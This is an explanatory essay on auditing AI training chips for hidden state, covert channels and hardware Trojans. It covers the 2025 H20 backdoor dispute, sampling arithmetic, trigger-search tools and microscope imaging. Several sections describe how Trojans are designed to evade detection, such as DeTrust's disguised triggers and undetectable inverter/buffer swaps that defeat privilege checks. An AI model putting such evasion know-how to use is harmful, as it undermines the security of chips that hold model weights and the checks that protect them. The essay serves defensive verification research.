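# Verifying that AI training chips hold no hidden state and leak no secrets

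## What an auditor would have to show

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). Training a leading model can use thousands of them for months. The companies and governments that buy or rent accelerators seldom design them and almost never manufacture them, and much of what the chips store and send is not visible to them.

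An AI training chip may have hidden state, which is stored information that can affect the chip's later behaviour and that its user can neither read nor clear. It may also have a covert channel, a path not meant for communication that a sender deliberately uses to pass information. Either could help someone copy a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or tamper with the training. Hardware security researchers have many ways to examine a finished chip, including its random number generators and reset logic. Whether such an examination can show that the chip has no hidden state or covert channel depends first on exactly what the auditor is trying to show.

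### The H20 dispute

In 2025 the Chinese government and Nvidia argued publicly about possible backdoors in the H20 chip, but they never settled on a claim that a test could decide. A backdoor is a hidden way round a system's normal access controls. The H20 is an accelerator that Nvidia developed to comply with US limits on exports to China. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 and let sales resume in July. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia and asked it to "explain the backdoor security risks associated with its H20 computing chips" and submit supporting documents (TRT World, 2025).

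The regulator's grounds were that US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. The first claim is true. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) pointed to the Chip Security Act, which two members of Congress had introduced in May and which had not advanced since. But a bill to require tracking is not evidence that the chips already have it, and if anything slightly suggests that they don't.

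An Nvidia spokesperson replied that the company's chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them". Almost a week after the summons, according to Thubron's *Nvidia says no backdoors, kill switches, or spyware in its chips*, the company's chief security officer, David Reber, issued a broader denial. In NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, he argued that a built-in remote control would be a gift to hackers. He cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption chip with deliberate government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. He wrote that product security should rest on internal testing, "independent validation" and compliance with standards. He named no test of the H20, no result and no outside examiner. On 22 August Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had "put to rest" the question and hoped its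 response to Beijing would be sufficient, Fortune (2025) reported.

Nvidia's accusers published no more evidence than Nvidia did. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*, published after Reber's post, reported that the regulator claimed to have information supporting its charge, but the statement TRT World quoted gives no technical detail. Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese state-media account, said a hardware backdoor could allow "remote shutdown", according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*. Jiang (2025) reported on a People's Daily opinion piece that demanded "convincing proof of security", although China Media Project disputes that the newspaper itself made the criticism.

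*China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that by 12 August Beijing had urged local companies to avoid the H20, especially for government and national-security work. In January 2026 Beijing restricted imports of the more powerful H200. *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (BGR, 2026) gave security concerns, support for domestic chipmakers and trade bargaining as possible motives. With so many possible motives, the restrictions are very weak evidence about the chips themselves. No technical finding or test accepted by both sides appears to have become public since.

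In the language of verification, Nvidia was the prover, the party that makes a claim about its hardware, and the regulator was the verifier, the party that checks it. Nvidia's first denial concerned remote access and control. It could be true even if a chip kept one customer's data where the next customer could find it, leaked secrets through its power draw, or had been altered by a factory without Nvidia's knowledge. The regulator, meanwhile, demanded proof without saying what would count as proof.

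### Where data can stay or leave

A usable claim has to name places. An accelerator, together with the circuit board that carries it, has at least these:

| Part | What it does | What can stay or leave |
|---|---|---|
| Registers | Hold numbers and control settings from one clock tick to the next | Old values stay if the designers gave a register no reset |
| Caches and other on-chip memory | Keep data close to the arithmetic units | Old contents can stay until something overwrites them; their presence also changes timing |
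| High-bandwidth memory | Holds weights and training data in stacks beside the processor | Many gigabytes that a quick reset may leave intact |
| Firmware processors | Run the vendor's own code for start-up, power and security | Private memory that the user cannot inspect |
| Fuses | Record identity, keys and settings, once | Permanent by design |
| Board flash | Stores firmware | Rewritable, and survives loss of power |
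| Entropy source | Draws unpredictable bits from physical noise | Output that looks random may be predictable, or may carry a message |
| Chip-to-chip links | Move data to other accelerators and the host computer | The order, spacing and unused fields of packets can carry information |
| Power and timing | By-products of computing | An observer can infer data from current draw or from how long an operation takes |

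The last row describes side channels, which are unintended physical or timing effects that let an observer infer secret data. Nobody has to plant them, though a saboteur can make them worse.

"Reset", like "backdoor", needs a precise definition, because it can mean restarting a job, resetting the chip while the power stays on, or switching off the whole board. These operations clear different rows of the table, and none of them clears fuses or flash. Engineers use the word "remanence" for information that remains in a device after someone has cleared it, reset it or switched it off. An auditor who reports that reset works would have to name the kind of reset and the rows it clears.

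The auditor also cannot look directly at most of these places. *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators*, by Islam, Tabassum and colleagues, divides the available methods into those that engineers apply to a design before manufacture and those they apply to silicon afterwards. Tests on silicon run at the chip's real speed, but the tester can see little of what happens inside. Analysis of the design makes everything visible, but it scales badly and generally cannot cover combinations of attacks. The survey found no standard platform for checking the security of accelerators. Most of the research it reviewed concerned GPUs, and TPUs and the newer chips for language models received little attention.

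### Three claims

"No hidden state or channel" is really three claims, and each can fail while the other two hold.

The fabrication claim is that the silicon matches the design. The design starts as register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes the chip's registers and the logic between them. It passes through several forms before reaching the factory as a layout, a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip. The claim holds if the layout does what the RTL describes and the finished chip has exactly the transistors and wires in the layout.

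The reset claim is that the design carries nothing across reset. The exit claim is that everything that leaves the chip is accounted for.

A chip may perfectly match a malicious design, or the factory may add a circuit to a clean one. Even if the chip matches its design and resets flawlessly, its power draw may still reveal the weights during a job, before any reset.

A chip can satisfy the fabrication claim and still fail the exit claim if someone else has a copy of its secret key. Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an essay on chip supply chains from a blockchain research organisation, describes the common practice of generating the key outside the chip and then burning it into fuses. Whoever generates the key can keep a copy, which would let them read messages that the user believes only the chip can decrypt. Inspecting the chip under a microscope would not reveal this, because every wire would be where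 it should be.

Of the three, the reset claim is the easiest to state exactly. Let *h* be a history, meaning everything that anyone fed into the chip before the reset. Let *s*(*h*) be the complete stored state that this history leaves behind, and *R*(*s*) the state after reset. Let *Obs*(*s*, *x*) be everything that a chosen observer sees when the chip starts in state *s* and receives the inputs *x*. Then the claim is:

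for all *h*, *h′* and *x*: *Obs*(*R*(*s*(*h*)), *x*) = *Obs*(*R*(*s*(*h′*)), *x*)

An auditor would have to show that, after a reset, the chip behaves identically when given identical inputs, whatever happened before the reset. Computer scientists call this property noninterference. More generally, it means that changing a secret, or an earlier user's data, changes nothing that a given observer can see.

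Suppose a chip counts completed jobs, reset does not clear the counter, and one output bit flips once the count reaches 1,000. An auditor who compares the chip's outputs after 10 jobs and after 20 finds no difference. The claim that the chip holds no hidden state is still false, because the same inputs produce a different output after 1,000 jobs. A 64-bit counter can hold about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ values, too many to test one by one, so engineers look for a mathematical proof over the RTL, which can cover all histories at once.

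The formula allows leftover bits after a reset, as long as they can never influence anything the observer sees. A user who reads memory back and finds only zeros has not shown that the formula is satisfied, because a firmware processor could still hold the old data and act on it later.

The auditor must also declare three choices. The first is what the observer can see. A chip whose response time depends on its history passes if *Obs* includes only output values, but fails if *Obs* also includes the clock cycle of each output. The second is how to handle randomness, because an entropy source makes even a chip with no hidden state behave differently from run to run. The auditor can treat the noise as an input and hold it fixed, or compare the probabilities of outcomes instead of the outcomes themselves. The third is which state to exempt, since some state has to persist, such as the chip's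 identity in its fuses. The auditor must list these exceptions and hold them constant across the two histories. A short list is better because someone could hide something in any entry.

The exit claim cannot be plain noninterference, because the results of training depend on the secret data, as they should. A workable version is conditional. If two sets of secret data would produce the same declared outputs, then everything else the observer sees must also be the same. Perfect equality is probably unachievable for power and timing, so "accounted for" may have to mean a limit on the rate of leakage. The tolerable limit depends on the secret. At one bit per second, a terabyte of weights would take about 250,000 years to leak, while a 256-bit encryption key would take just over four minutes.

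Each available check mainly addresses one claim. Comparing images of the silicon with the layout addresses the fabrication claim, within the limits of microscope resolution. A proof over the RTL addresses the reset claim for the design, but applies to a physical chip only if the fabrication claim also holds. Reading an accelerator's memory after a reset tests the reset claim on a physical chip, but only for the histories the auditor tries and the locations she can read.

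A search for hardware Trojans, which are deliberate malicious changes to a chip's design or manufacture, can disprove any of the claims but will rarely prove one. Tests of random number generators are relevant to the exit claim, and also to the reset claim if a generator keeps stored values. Bit-exact replay repeats a computation on other hardware and requires every output bit to match. This prevents messages from being hidden in the numerical results, but not from being sent through timing or power use. Network filters and shielding around the machine address the exit claim directly and don't require trust in the chip, but they can't stop a chip from spoiling the training undetected.

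Attestation alone establishes none of the claims, though vendors often offer it as assurance. According to Islam and colleagues, Nvidia's H100 contains a hardware root of trust, a block that lets the chip cryptographically sign reports on its own integrity. The signing key is inside the chip being audited, so an altered chip with a genuine key could sign an identical report.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make a similar division in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper on how rival states could check each other's compliance with rules on large-scale AI. The paper had not yet gone through formal peer review. The authors separate security features inside the chip from external devices such as network taps and power meters. They list checking whether a scanned layout matches its design code, which is most of the fabrication claim, as an open research problem. They argue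 that some of the external devices could be fitted to chips that nobody trusts, but expect both approaches to remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress.

### Accidents, plants and adversaries

Intent makes no difference to the three claims. A chip that carries data across reset has hidden state even if nobody designed it to. Spectre and Meltdown, processor vulnerabilities that researchers disclosed in 2018, were accidental flaws that let one program infer another's secrets through timing. Affected processors had been on sale for years, and their manufacturers could have truthfully sworn that they had planted no backdoor.

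A million clean test runs are decent evidence against accidental flaws but weak evidence against a competent saboteur. Accidental flaws arise independently of the tests, so a wide enough variety of tests has a fair chance of finding them. Someone who plants a Trojan can study the tests first and choose a trigger (the input, sequence or count that activates it) that those tests will not produce.

The auditor therefore has to say whom she suspects, because that determines what she can assume. Flashbots recommends stating such assumptions openly, for example that a result holds if a certain number of the parties in the supply chain are honest, and estimating the cost and difficulty of an attack.

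An auditor who suspects the designer can't use the design files as the standard for checking the chip, because the files themselves need to be examined. She has to read the RTL herself, or give up on inspecting the inside of the chip and monitor its outputs. Beijing was in this position with Nvidia. An American buyer of the same chip might trust Nvidia but worry about the factory, and would need a different audit.

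An honest designer's chip may still be insecure, because design teams license ready-made blocks from suppliers. Flashbots gives memory controllers and clock circuits as typical examples. In this case the auditor can trust the designer's own code but not the licensed blocks, whose source the suppliers may refuse to publish.

When the auditor suspects the factory, she uses the designer's layout as the golden reference, a layout or chip that she trusts to be correct and compares others against. But the factory also supplies the standard cells, the ready-made small circuits, such as inverters, from which digital chips are assembled. Part of the designer's layout is therefore the factory's own work, so she needs to check the cells as well.

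After leaving the factory, chips are packaged, tested, shipped and assembled into servers. Flashbots counts as many as ten parties that may gain access to a chip in the steps before delivery. If the auditor suspects tampering only after the factory, she can use a chip straight off the production line as the golden reference and focus on the board, its flash memory and any added parts. *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that H200 chips for China, which are assembled in Taiwan, have to pass through the United States so that the US government can collect a 25 per cent tariff. One Chinese company with US approval to build the chips into servers had an empty building as its listed address. The report alleges no tampering, but an auditor who relies on a record of who handled the chips would have trouble completing it.

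The weakest adversary is another tenant, a different customer on the same rented machine, who has only software access and so cannot change the chip. For this adversary, the auditor can assume that the vendor's documents are accurate and the chip has not been tampered with, and look for unintended leaks: data that survives between customers, or timing that one customer can measure while another works.

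A rival state may be behind any of these parties, since it can compel, bribe or infiltrate them. It may also own the chips. In the agreements that Baker and colleagues consider, the inspected state physically controls the accelerators and may be determined to hide a violation, while fearing that the inspectors' devices will steal its models. Neither side can then trust equipment vetted only in the other's laboratory, so they have to vet it jointly.

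### How many chips to inspect

Even a perfect examination covers only the chips on the bench. Suppose someone has altered a fraction *p* of a large delivery. The auditor picks *n* chips at random, and her inspection never misses an alteration. Each pick is clean with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them are clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one altered chip is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

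If 1 per cent of the chips are altered and 300 are inspected, (0.99)³⁰⁰ is about 0.049, so *P*, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered chip, is about 95 per cent. The size of the delivery hardly matters, so 300 inspections work nearly as well for 100,000 chips as for 10,000.

That result depends heavily on the assumption that an inspection "never misses". If each inspection finds an alteration only half the time, *P* drops to about 78 per cent; at one time in ten, it drops to about 26 per cent. Those figures also assume that the misses are independent. If the alteration is too small for the auditor's microscope, all 300 inspections miss it and *P* is zero. Comparing the chips with one another does not help when every chip has the same change, and Flashbots give this case as the reason for needing a trusted reference.

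An auditor who finds no altered chips in a sample cannot conclude that the delivery has none. If 1,000 chips in a delivery of 100,000 were altered (1 per cent), a random sample of 300 would include none of them about one time in twenty. If 100 were altered (0.1 per cent), a sample of that size would include none of them about three times in four.

An adversary who wants a particular laboratory's weights may need to alter only one chip, provided that the weights pass through it. A random sample of 300 chips from 10,000 has a 3 per cent chance of including that chip. To raise the chance to 95 per cent, the auditor would have to inspect 9,500 chips, which would leave the buyer with 500 if inspection destroys the chips. Sampling also cannot detect a chip that is swapped in after the sample has been sent for testing.

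## Searching for hidden triggers by testing and design analysis

The cheapest way to inspect a chip is to run it and compare its outputs with those its specification requires. Chipmakers already test the chips they sell this way to catch manufacturing faults. But a chip containing a hardware Trojan can compute everything correctly until something triggers the Trojan's payload, the harmful action it was built to perform. *VeriTrust* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2013) points out that ordinary tests check whether a chip performs its specified functions and are not meant to find extra ones.

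An auditor can still hope to set off the trigger by chance. Her prospects depend mostly on how long the trigger is.

### How long a random search takes

Suppose the trigger is one particular 64-bit value arriving at one particular place in the chip. At a billion random trials a second, one chip would take about 585 years on average to hit the right value out of 2⁶⁴. Testing 100,000 chips in parallel cuts the average to about two days. The largest AI companies have clusters of that size, so a determined owner could find a 64-bit trigger this way.

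Exhaustive testing is not a practical way to find a 128-bit trigger. The same 100,000 chips would need about 10¹⁷ years to try every value, which is millions of times the age of the universe. The saboteur needs only some dozens of extra gates for the longer trigger, on a chip that has billions.

Even for the 64-bit trigger, two days is close to the best case. For a 95 per cent chance of success, the auditor needs about six days. If only 1 per cent of the chips contain the Trojan, 99 per cent of the work goes to clean chips and the average search time rises to seven months. She also has to know where the trigger is, since values sent down one internal path do nothing to a Trojan connected to another. She has to notice when the trigger fires too, but every output bit may still be correct if the payload leaks data through the chip's power draw.

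A trigger can also be a sequence of events. Four specific 32-bit commands in the right order are as unlikely to occur by chance as one specific 128-bit value.

If the trigger depends on elapsed time, testing more chips doesn't help. After two days of testing on 100,000 chips, each chip has run for only two days, so a counter set for 90 days has not gone off on any of them. A four-month training run would set it off. Users could prevent this by resetting the chips every week, but only if the reset clears the counter, which depends on the reset claim.

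An auditor can make tests harder for a saboteur to prepare for. Many chips contain a built-in self-test (BIST), which feeds a fixed set of patterns through the logic and compresses the responses into a short signature, typically 32 bits long. An accidental fault has roughly a one in four billion chance of producing the correct signature, but a saboteur who knows the patterns can look for an alteration that produces it. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues, 2015) proposes choosing the patterns only after the chip is made. The user or a trusted third party could program the chip with a key that determines the patterns, or a remote system could send different patterns for each test. Both methods would make it much harder to tailor a Trojan to the test, but the test would still be no more likely to hit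 a 128-bit trigger.

### Fingerprinting by power and timing

A dormant Trojan may still draw a little current or slow down the wires it connects to. The auditor can look for these effects by fingerprinting, without having to set off the trigger. She runs the same inputs through each of a group of trusted chips and records their power draw, their electromagnetic emissions or the delay along chosen paths. The average and spread of these recordings are her baseline. She then runs the same inputs through the suspect chips and sets aside any whose recordings fall outside the spread.

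Transistors vary slightly from chip to chip, so even chips without a Trojan differ in power and speed. If they differ by 5 per cent and a Trojan adds 0.001 per cent, the Trojan is invisible in the total. Repeating the measurement averages away instrument noise, but not the chip's own deviation from the baseline, which is the same every time. *DeTrust* (Zhang, Yuan and Xu, 2014) described several newer techniques as promising, including one that estimates the properties of individual gates to correct for this variation.

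According to Dubrova and colleagues, fingerprinting can typically detect a Trojan only if it makes up at least a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the design. On an accelerator with 100 billion transistors, one ten-thousandth is ten million transistors. Some of the Trojans that Zhang and colleagues built for *DeTrust* had only 148 to 184 gates, which is fewer than a thousand transistors at four per gate. An auditor could probably detect Trojans smaller than ten million transistors by exercising a small region at a time, or by comparing an accelerator's many identical cores with one another. But detecting Trojans as small as those in *DeTrust* would require about a ten-thousandfold improvement, and comparing cores would not reveal a Trojan that was in every core.

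Random testing works best on simple triggers and fingerprinting on large, complex ones. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) argues that using both still leaves a gap, because researchers have already demonstrated a Trojan that is both small and hard to set off.

Fingerprinting also requires trusted chips. If the auditor suspects the factory of altering only some of the chips, she can fingerprint a handful, then take them apart and inspect them under a microscope to confirm that they were clean. If she suspects the designer, she has no clean chips to fingerprint, because a Trojan inserted at the design stage is in every chip, as Zhang and colleagues note.

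### Searching the RTL for idle logic

An auditor who has the RTL can look for the trigger itself. Buyers of accelerators rarely have it, so these searches are mostly for designers checking their own work and the blocks they license.

*When a Patch is Not Enough* (2018) concludes that even combinations of verification methods will miss serious bugs. It draws on an evaluation of the leading methods and on *Hack@DAC 2018*, a competition in which 54 teams spent 12 weeks hunting for security bugs that the organisers had inserted into a chip's RTL. The paper also demonstrates a working software attack that exploits one of the bugs that escaped detection.

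Automated searches take advantage of a problem for the saboteur: the rarity that hides a trigger from testing also makes it unusual as a piece of logic. Take a circuit that should output 1 only when two inputs, *d*₁ and *d*₂, are both 1. A Trojan adds two trigger inputs, *t*₁ and *t*₂, and when both are 1 the output no longer depends on *d*₁:

*f* = *d*₁*d*₂ + *t*₁*t*₂*d*₂

Here writing two inputs side by side means "and", and the plus sign means "or".

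FANCI, a tool that Waksman, Suozzo and Sethumadhavan published in 2013, measures how much each input matters. The control value of an input is the share of all input patterns in which flipping that input changes the output:

*CV* = (patterns in which flipping the input changes the output) / (all patterns)

The example has four inputs, so there are 16 possible input patterns. Flipping *t*₁ changes the output in two of them, which gives it a control value of 0.125, compared with 0.375 for *d*₁ and 0.625 for *d*₂. In a circuit that recognises one 64-bit value, each bit has a control value of about 2⁻⁶³. FANCI combines the control values of all the inputs that feed a signal, for example by taking their mean, and flags the signal if the result is below a threshold. The tool's creators suggested a threshold of 0.001. The search needs no test runs, so it doesn't depend on a trustworthy testing team,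 but a saboteur can run the same tool on his own Trojan before he submits it.

VeriTrust does use test runs. Zhang and colleagues assumed that engineers would notice any Trojan that fired during testing, so a hidden one must respond only to input patterns that the tests never produced. VeriTrust lets the output for those patterns take any value, simplifies the circuit accordingly, and treats any input that no longer affects the output as suspicious. In the example, if no test sets *t*₁ and *t*₂ to 1 together, the second term drops out and both trigger inputs become redundant.

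The researchers tested VeriTrust on an open-source design built around the OpenRISC processor, using the 17 test cases that came with it. They inserted 24 Trojans in the RTL and nine in the netlist, the list of connected gates that software generates from the RTL, and VeriTrust detected all 33. An earlier method from 2010, which looks for pairs of signals that stay equal in every test, missed several. VeriTrust produced a shorter list of suspects than the earlier method, though of the same order of magnitude, and testing took about 35 per cent longer. Some false alarms are unavoidable, because tests also leave legitimate logic unexercised. But the researchers claimed that VeriTrust was guaranteed to detect any Trojan that adds a function without removing one.

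About a year later, *DeTrust*, by three of the same researchers, showed that this guarantee did not hold. They redesigned known Trojans to look more like ordinary logic and put ten of them into the OpenRISC design. They used five of the 17 test cases while building the Trojans and kept the other 12 for the trial. No Trojan fired during those 12 tests, and neither VeriTrust nor the 2010 method flagged any of them.

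FANCI did no better at its suggested threshold. The researchers then raised the threshold until FANCI just caught the Trojans in five circuits, and counted how much honest logic it flagged as well:

| Circuit | Gates in circuit | Gates in Trojan | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| s15850 | 10,369 | 148 | 34.8% |
| s38417 | 24,370 | 148 | 34.2% |
| s38584 | 21,066 | 148 | 30.8% |
| wb_conmax | 75,352 | 178 | 40.1% |
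| OpenRISC | 143,172 | 184 | 44.1% |

An engineer who has to examine 44 per cent of a processor's signals by hand has not gained much from the tool.

Both tools examine the logic between one set of registers and the next. Zhang and colleagues considered extending them to follow signals over several clock cycles, which could expose the redesigned Trojans. But the work grows exponentially with the number of cycles, and the auditor doesn't know how many to allow for. In the worst case, the auditor would have to check every state of the chip. The researchers suggested concentrating on the most critical components, such as an encryption module, and the circuits that can influence them. Finding those circuits requires analyzing information flow, and the researchers left open how to carry out the security analysis as a whole.

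### A guarantee for time-based triggers

*Bomberman*, by Trippel, Shin and colleagues, tries to eliminate one class of Trojan completely instead of finding every kind. This class consists of triggers that go off once the chip has run long enough. The paper defines such a trigger by how its stored value behaves while the trigger is dormant. The value never repeats without a reset, because a repeating value would not measure time. It also never takes every possible value, because a trigger that had done so without causing harm would be harmless.

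The Bomberman tool starts by treating every register as suspicious, along with combinations of registers that could work together as a counter. It then simulates the design and clears any that repeat a value or take every possible value. Engineers examine the rest. Because the definition is based on behaviour, it also covers counters that advance irregularly or whose values look random.

The researchers planted six variants in each of four open-source designs: two processors, a serial-port controller and an encryption accelerator. Bomberman detected all of them, with a false-positive rate below 1.2 per cent. The simulations covered less than a million clock cycles, or under a thousandth of a second on a one-gigahertz chip. Bomberman can therefore find a 90-day counter without simulating 90 days of operation, which no test of outputs could do.

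Trippel (2021), in *Developing Trustworthy Hardware with Security-Driven Design*, claims that the method has no false negatives. This is convincing under the definition, since a real time-based trigger can't meet either condition for being cleared. False positives may be a bigger problem on an accelerator. A legitimate 64-bit cycle counter won't repeat or exhaust its values during a short simulation either, so engineers would have to clear it by hand. If 1 per cent of the registers in a ten-million-register design remained flagged, they would have 100,000 to explain.

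The guarantee doesn't cover triggers that wait for particular data. Trippel and colleagues argue that a saboteur forced to use them would need a larger circuit, which fingerprinting could detect, and some way to interact with the chip after delivery. I find neither point very reassuring for AI training.

A circuit that is large relative to a small processor can still be tiny relative to an accelerator. Training data also often comes from the public internet, so a saboteur might get data of their choosing to the chip without access to the machine.

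### AI-assisted searches

Researchers now use language models to read RTL, suggest what an attacker might target, and write tests and formal properties. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work and finds that the models can speed up many verification tasks. It also warns that models hallucinate, so engineers should rely on their output only when simulation or formal proof supports it.

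Their case study used NVDLA, an open-source accelerator design from Nvidia. An automated workflow examined one module, which receives configuration requests and forwards them to the rest of the accelerator. It found that the module had no privilege check, planned tests and ran 31 requests in simulation. Thirty reached the accelerator's other units, and the workflow flagged each as a security violation. The remaining request went to an unmapped address. The authors limit their conclusion to this module, because the rest of a chip might block unauthorised requests before they reach it.

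This is a useful result on a real accelerator design, but NVDLA is much smaller than a training GPU, and a missing check is easier to find than deliberately disguised logic. The 2025 review by Islam and colleagues mentions a neural network that searches RTL for Trojans. Neither review gives a detection rate for AI-assisted Trojan searches on either benchmark circuits or full-size accelerators.

High scores on the usual benchmarks would be weak evidence that an AI tool can catch new Trojans. FANCI and VeriTrust both caught every Trojan they were tested on from Trust-Hub, a public collection, but *DeTrust* later presented Trojans that evaded both tools. A blind trial, with new Trojans hidden in a design the size of a training accelerator, would be much better evidence, but nobody appears to have published one. Until someone does, AI tools are more useful for finding Trojans than for ruling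 them out. Engineers can confirm a reported Trojan by triggering it in simulation, but they have no comparable way to confirm a report that a design contains none.

### What a clean result supports

The arithmetic for sampling chips also applies to test runs. After a billion clean random trials, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that random inputs of the kind she tried cause a visible fault less than about three times in a billion. She can't conclude anything from these trials about an input that a saboteur has chosen.

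After a clean fingerprinting test, she can say that the chips differ from her reference chips by no more than a stated amount. After a clean result from FANCI or VeriTrust, she can say that the tool flagged nothing in the RTL as suspicious, and she should give the threshold or the tests she used.

Once engineers have explained every register that Bomberman leaves on the list, she can make a stronger statement, that the RTL contains no time-based trigger of the kind the tool defines. She also needs the fabrication claim to say the same of the chip.

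## Comparing the silicon with its layout

A Trojan that never fires during testing still consists of transistors and wires. An auditor can look for these by taking a chip apart, photographing it under a microscope and comparing the pictures with the layout the designer sent to the factory. A 128-bit trigger is no harder to find this way than a short one, and may be easier because it takes up more room.

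Imaging effort also grows more slowly than testing effort as chips gain more gates. Adato, Uyar and colleagues (2016) point out in *Rapid Mapping of Digital Integrated Circuit Logic Gates via Multi-Spectral Backside Imaging* that the number of structures to photograph rises only in proportion to the number of gates, while digital tests cannot cover all of a modern chip's possible states.

Since the comparison takes the layout as correct, it suits an auditor who suspects the factory but trusts the designer.

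### From a packaged chip to a list of mismatches

The auditor first chooses which chips to destroy. She should pick them herself, at random from the delivery, because a supplier could pick clean ones.

The package contains the die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuit. The factory builds the die in layers, with the transistors at the bottom and the wires above them. Small metal plugs called vias connect one layer to the next. Technicians can work from the front, polishing or etching away one layer at a time and photographing what each step exposes, which shows both the wires and the transistors. They can also work from the back, removing silicon until they reach the transistors. This takes fewer steps but doesn't show the upper wires.

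In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues imaged chips from the back. They milled away most of the silicon, etched off the rest with a chemical and photographed the exposed layer of standard cells with a scanning electron microscope (SEM), which sweeps a beam of electrons across a surface and records the electrons that come back. Each type of cell has its own arrangement of vias, which appear as bright dots, so the pictures can show which cell is where.

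One SEM image covers only a tiny area, so even a small chip needs several thousand. Software stitches them into a mosaic and lines it up with the layout. Puschner and colleagues had to correct the mosaic's perspective as well as shift, rotate and scale it, because small stitching errors had made it slightly trapezoidal. Without that correction, the software could not cut out each cell in the right place.

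The software then looks for added and replaced cells. Where the layout has only filler, the blank cells that occupy gaps between working ones, vias suggest that someone has added a working cell. Everywhere else, the software compares the picture of each cell with a reference picture of the type the layout specifies, and flags poor matches as possible replacements.

People review the mismatches the software flags, since dirt and blurred images also cause them. On a 28-nanometre chip, a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*.

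### A blind trial on four chips

Puschner and colleagues published their trial in 2023. They had four chips from different manufacturing generations, or nodes. Engineers name nodes by a length in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for finer features. Moos had designed the chips during his doctoral research, so the team had the layouts as well as the silicon.

A "red team" made ten changes to each chip's design files. It could not alter the finished silicon, but changing the layout produces the same kind of mismatch between the two. Four of the changes made it look as if the factory had added a cell, and six as if the factory had replaced one. A "blue team" then had to find the changes without knowing what or where they were.

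| Node | Cells | Area | SEM time | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.089 mm² | 34 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.848 mm² | 23 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.052 mm² | 53 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.962 mm² | 36 hours | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. It also raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, few enough for one person to check in a day or two. The comparison software took two to five hours per chip, much less time than the microscope took.

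Imaging can detect added cells even when a Trojan is too small for power fingerprinting. The smallest Trojans in *DeTrust* had 148 gates, far too few for fingerprinting to detect on an accelerator. If a factory added that many cells and the inspection had only a 50% chance of detecting each one, it would almost certainly detect at least one, provided that the misses were independent.

Replaced cells are harder to detect. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip, and most of the false alarms came from that chip too. Puschner and colleagues suggested that less noisy images and better algorithms would help. But six replacements on one chip are too few to show whether the cells were missed because the images were too poor or because the cells looked too alike.

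### Cells that look the same

To separate these explanations, *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the published images, reducing each type of cell to the positions of its vias. For each type, it aligned 50 randomly chosen copies and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them, which removed nearly all the noise in individual images.

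They then laid the resulting patterns over one another in pairs. If *m* vias coincide and *u* have no partner, the similarity score is

*S* = *m* / (*m* + *u*)

Two vias coincide if they are less than half the node's minimum feature spacing apart. In one example, 12 vias coincided and four did not, which gave a score of 0.75. The researchers compared only cells of equal width, since cells of different widths could not replace each other. They also excluded pairs of cells with the same function, since swapping them is harmless.

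The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 at the three older nodes and 0.5 at 28 nm. Five pairs at 28 nm scored 1, meaning the two cells in each pair had indistinguishable via patterns. Four of these paired an inverter with a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged. The fifth paired an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, with an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 when they agree. In all five pairs, one cell outputs the opposite of the other. The 90 nm and 40 nm libraries had one indistinguishable pair each. The 65 nm library had none, although its closest pair scored 0.97.

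A sharper image of the same kind would not solve the problem, because the averaged patterns already had almost no noise. The nine cell types in the five pairs make up only about 9,600 of the 1.5 million cells on the 28 nm chip, but a saboteur may need very few of them.

Dorschel and colleagues demonstrated this on Ibex, a small open-source processor. Replacing two cells in a 28 nm version, or three in a 65 nm version, made the circuit that checks privileges approve every request. Any program could then read memory reserved for the operating system, including secret keys. The replacement cells connect to the wires above in the same places as the originals, so the rest of the layout did not change.

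The researchers laid out both versions in full and simulated them, but manufactured neither. They concluded that an inspection would miss the swaps because the published images already contained almost all the cells they used. Their finding holds for those images, and they note that other kinds of microscopy might distinguish some of the pairs.

A simple functional test would have caught this Trojan because it has no trigger and lets any program access forbidden memory. Dorschel and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a version with a trigger would need many more replaced cells. They did not build one, so it remains unclear whether invisible swaps alone are enough to make a Trojan that also goes undetected in functional tests.

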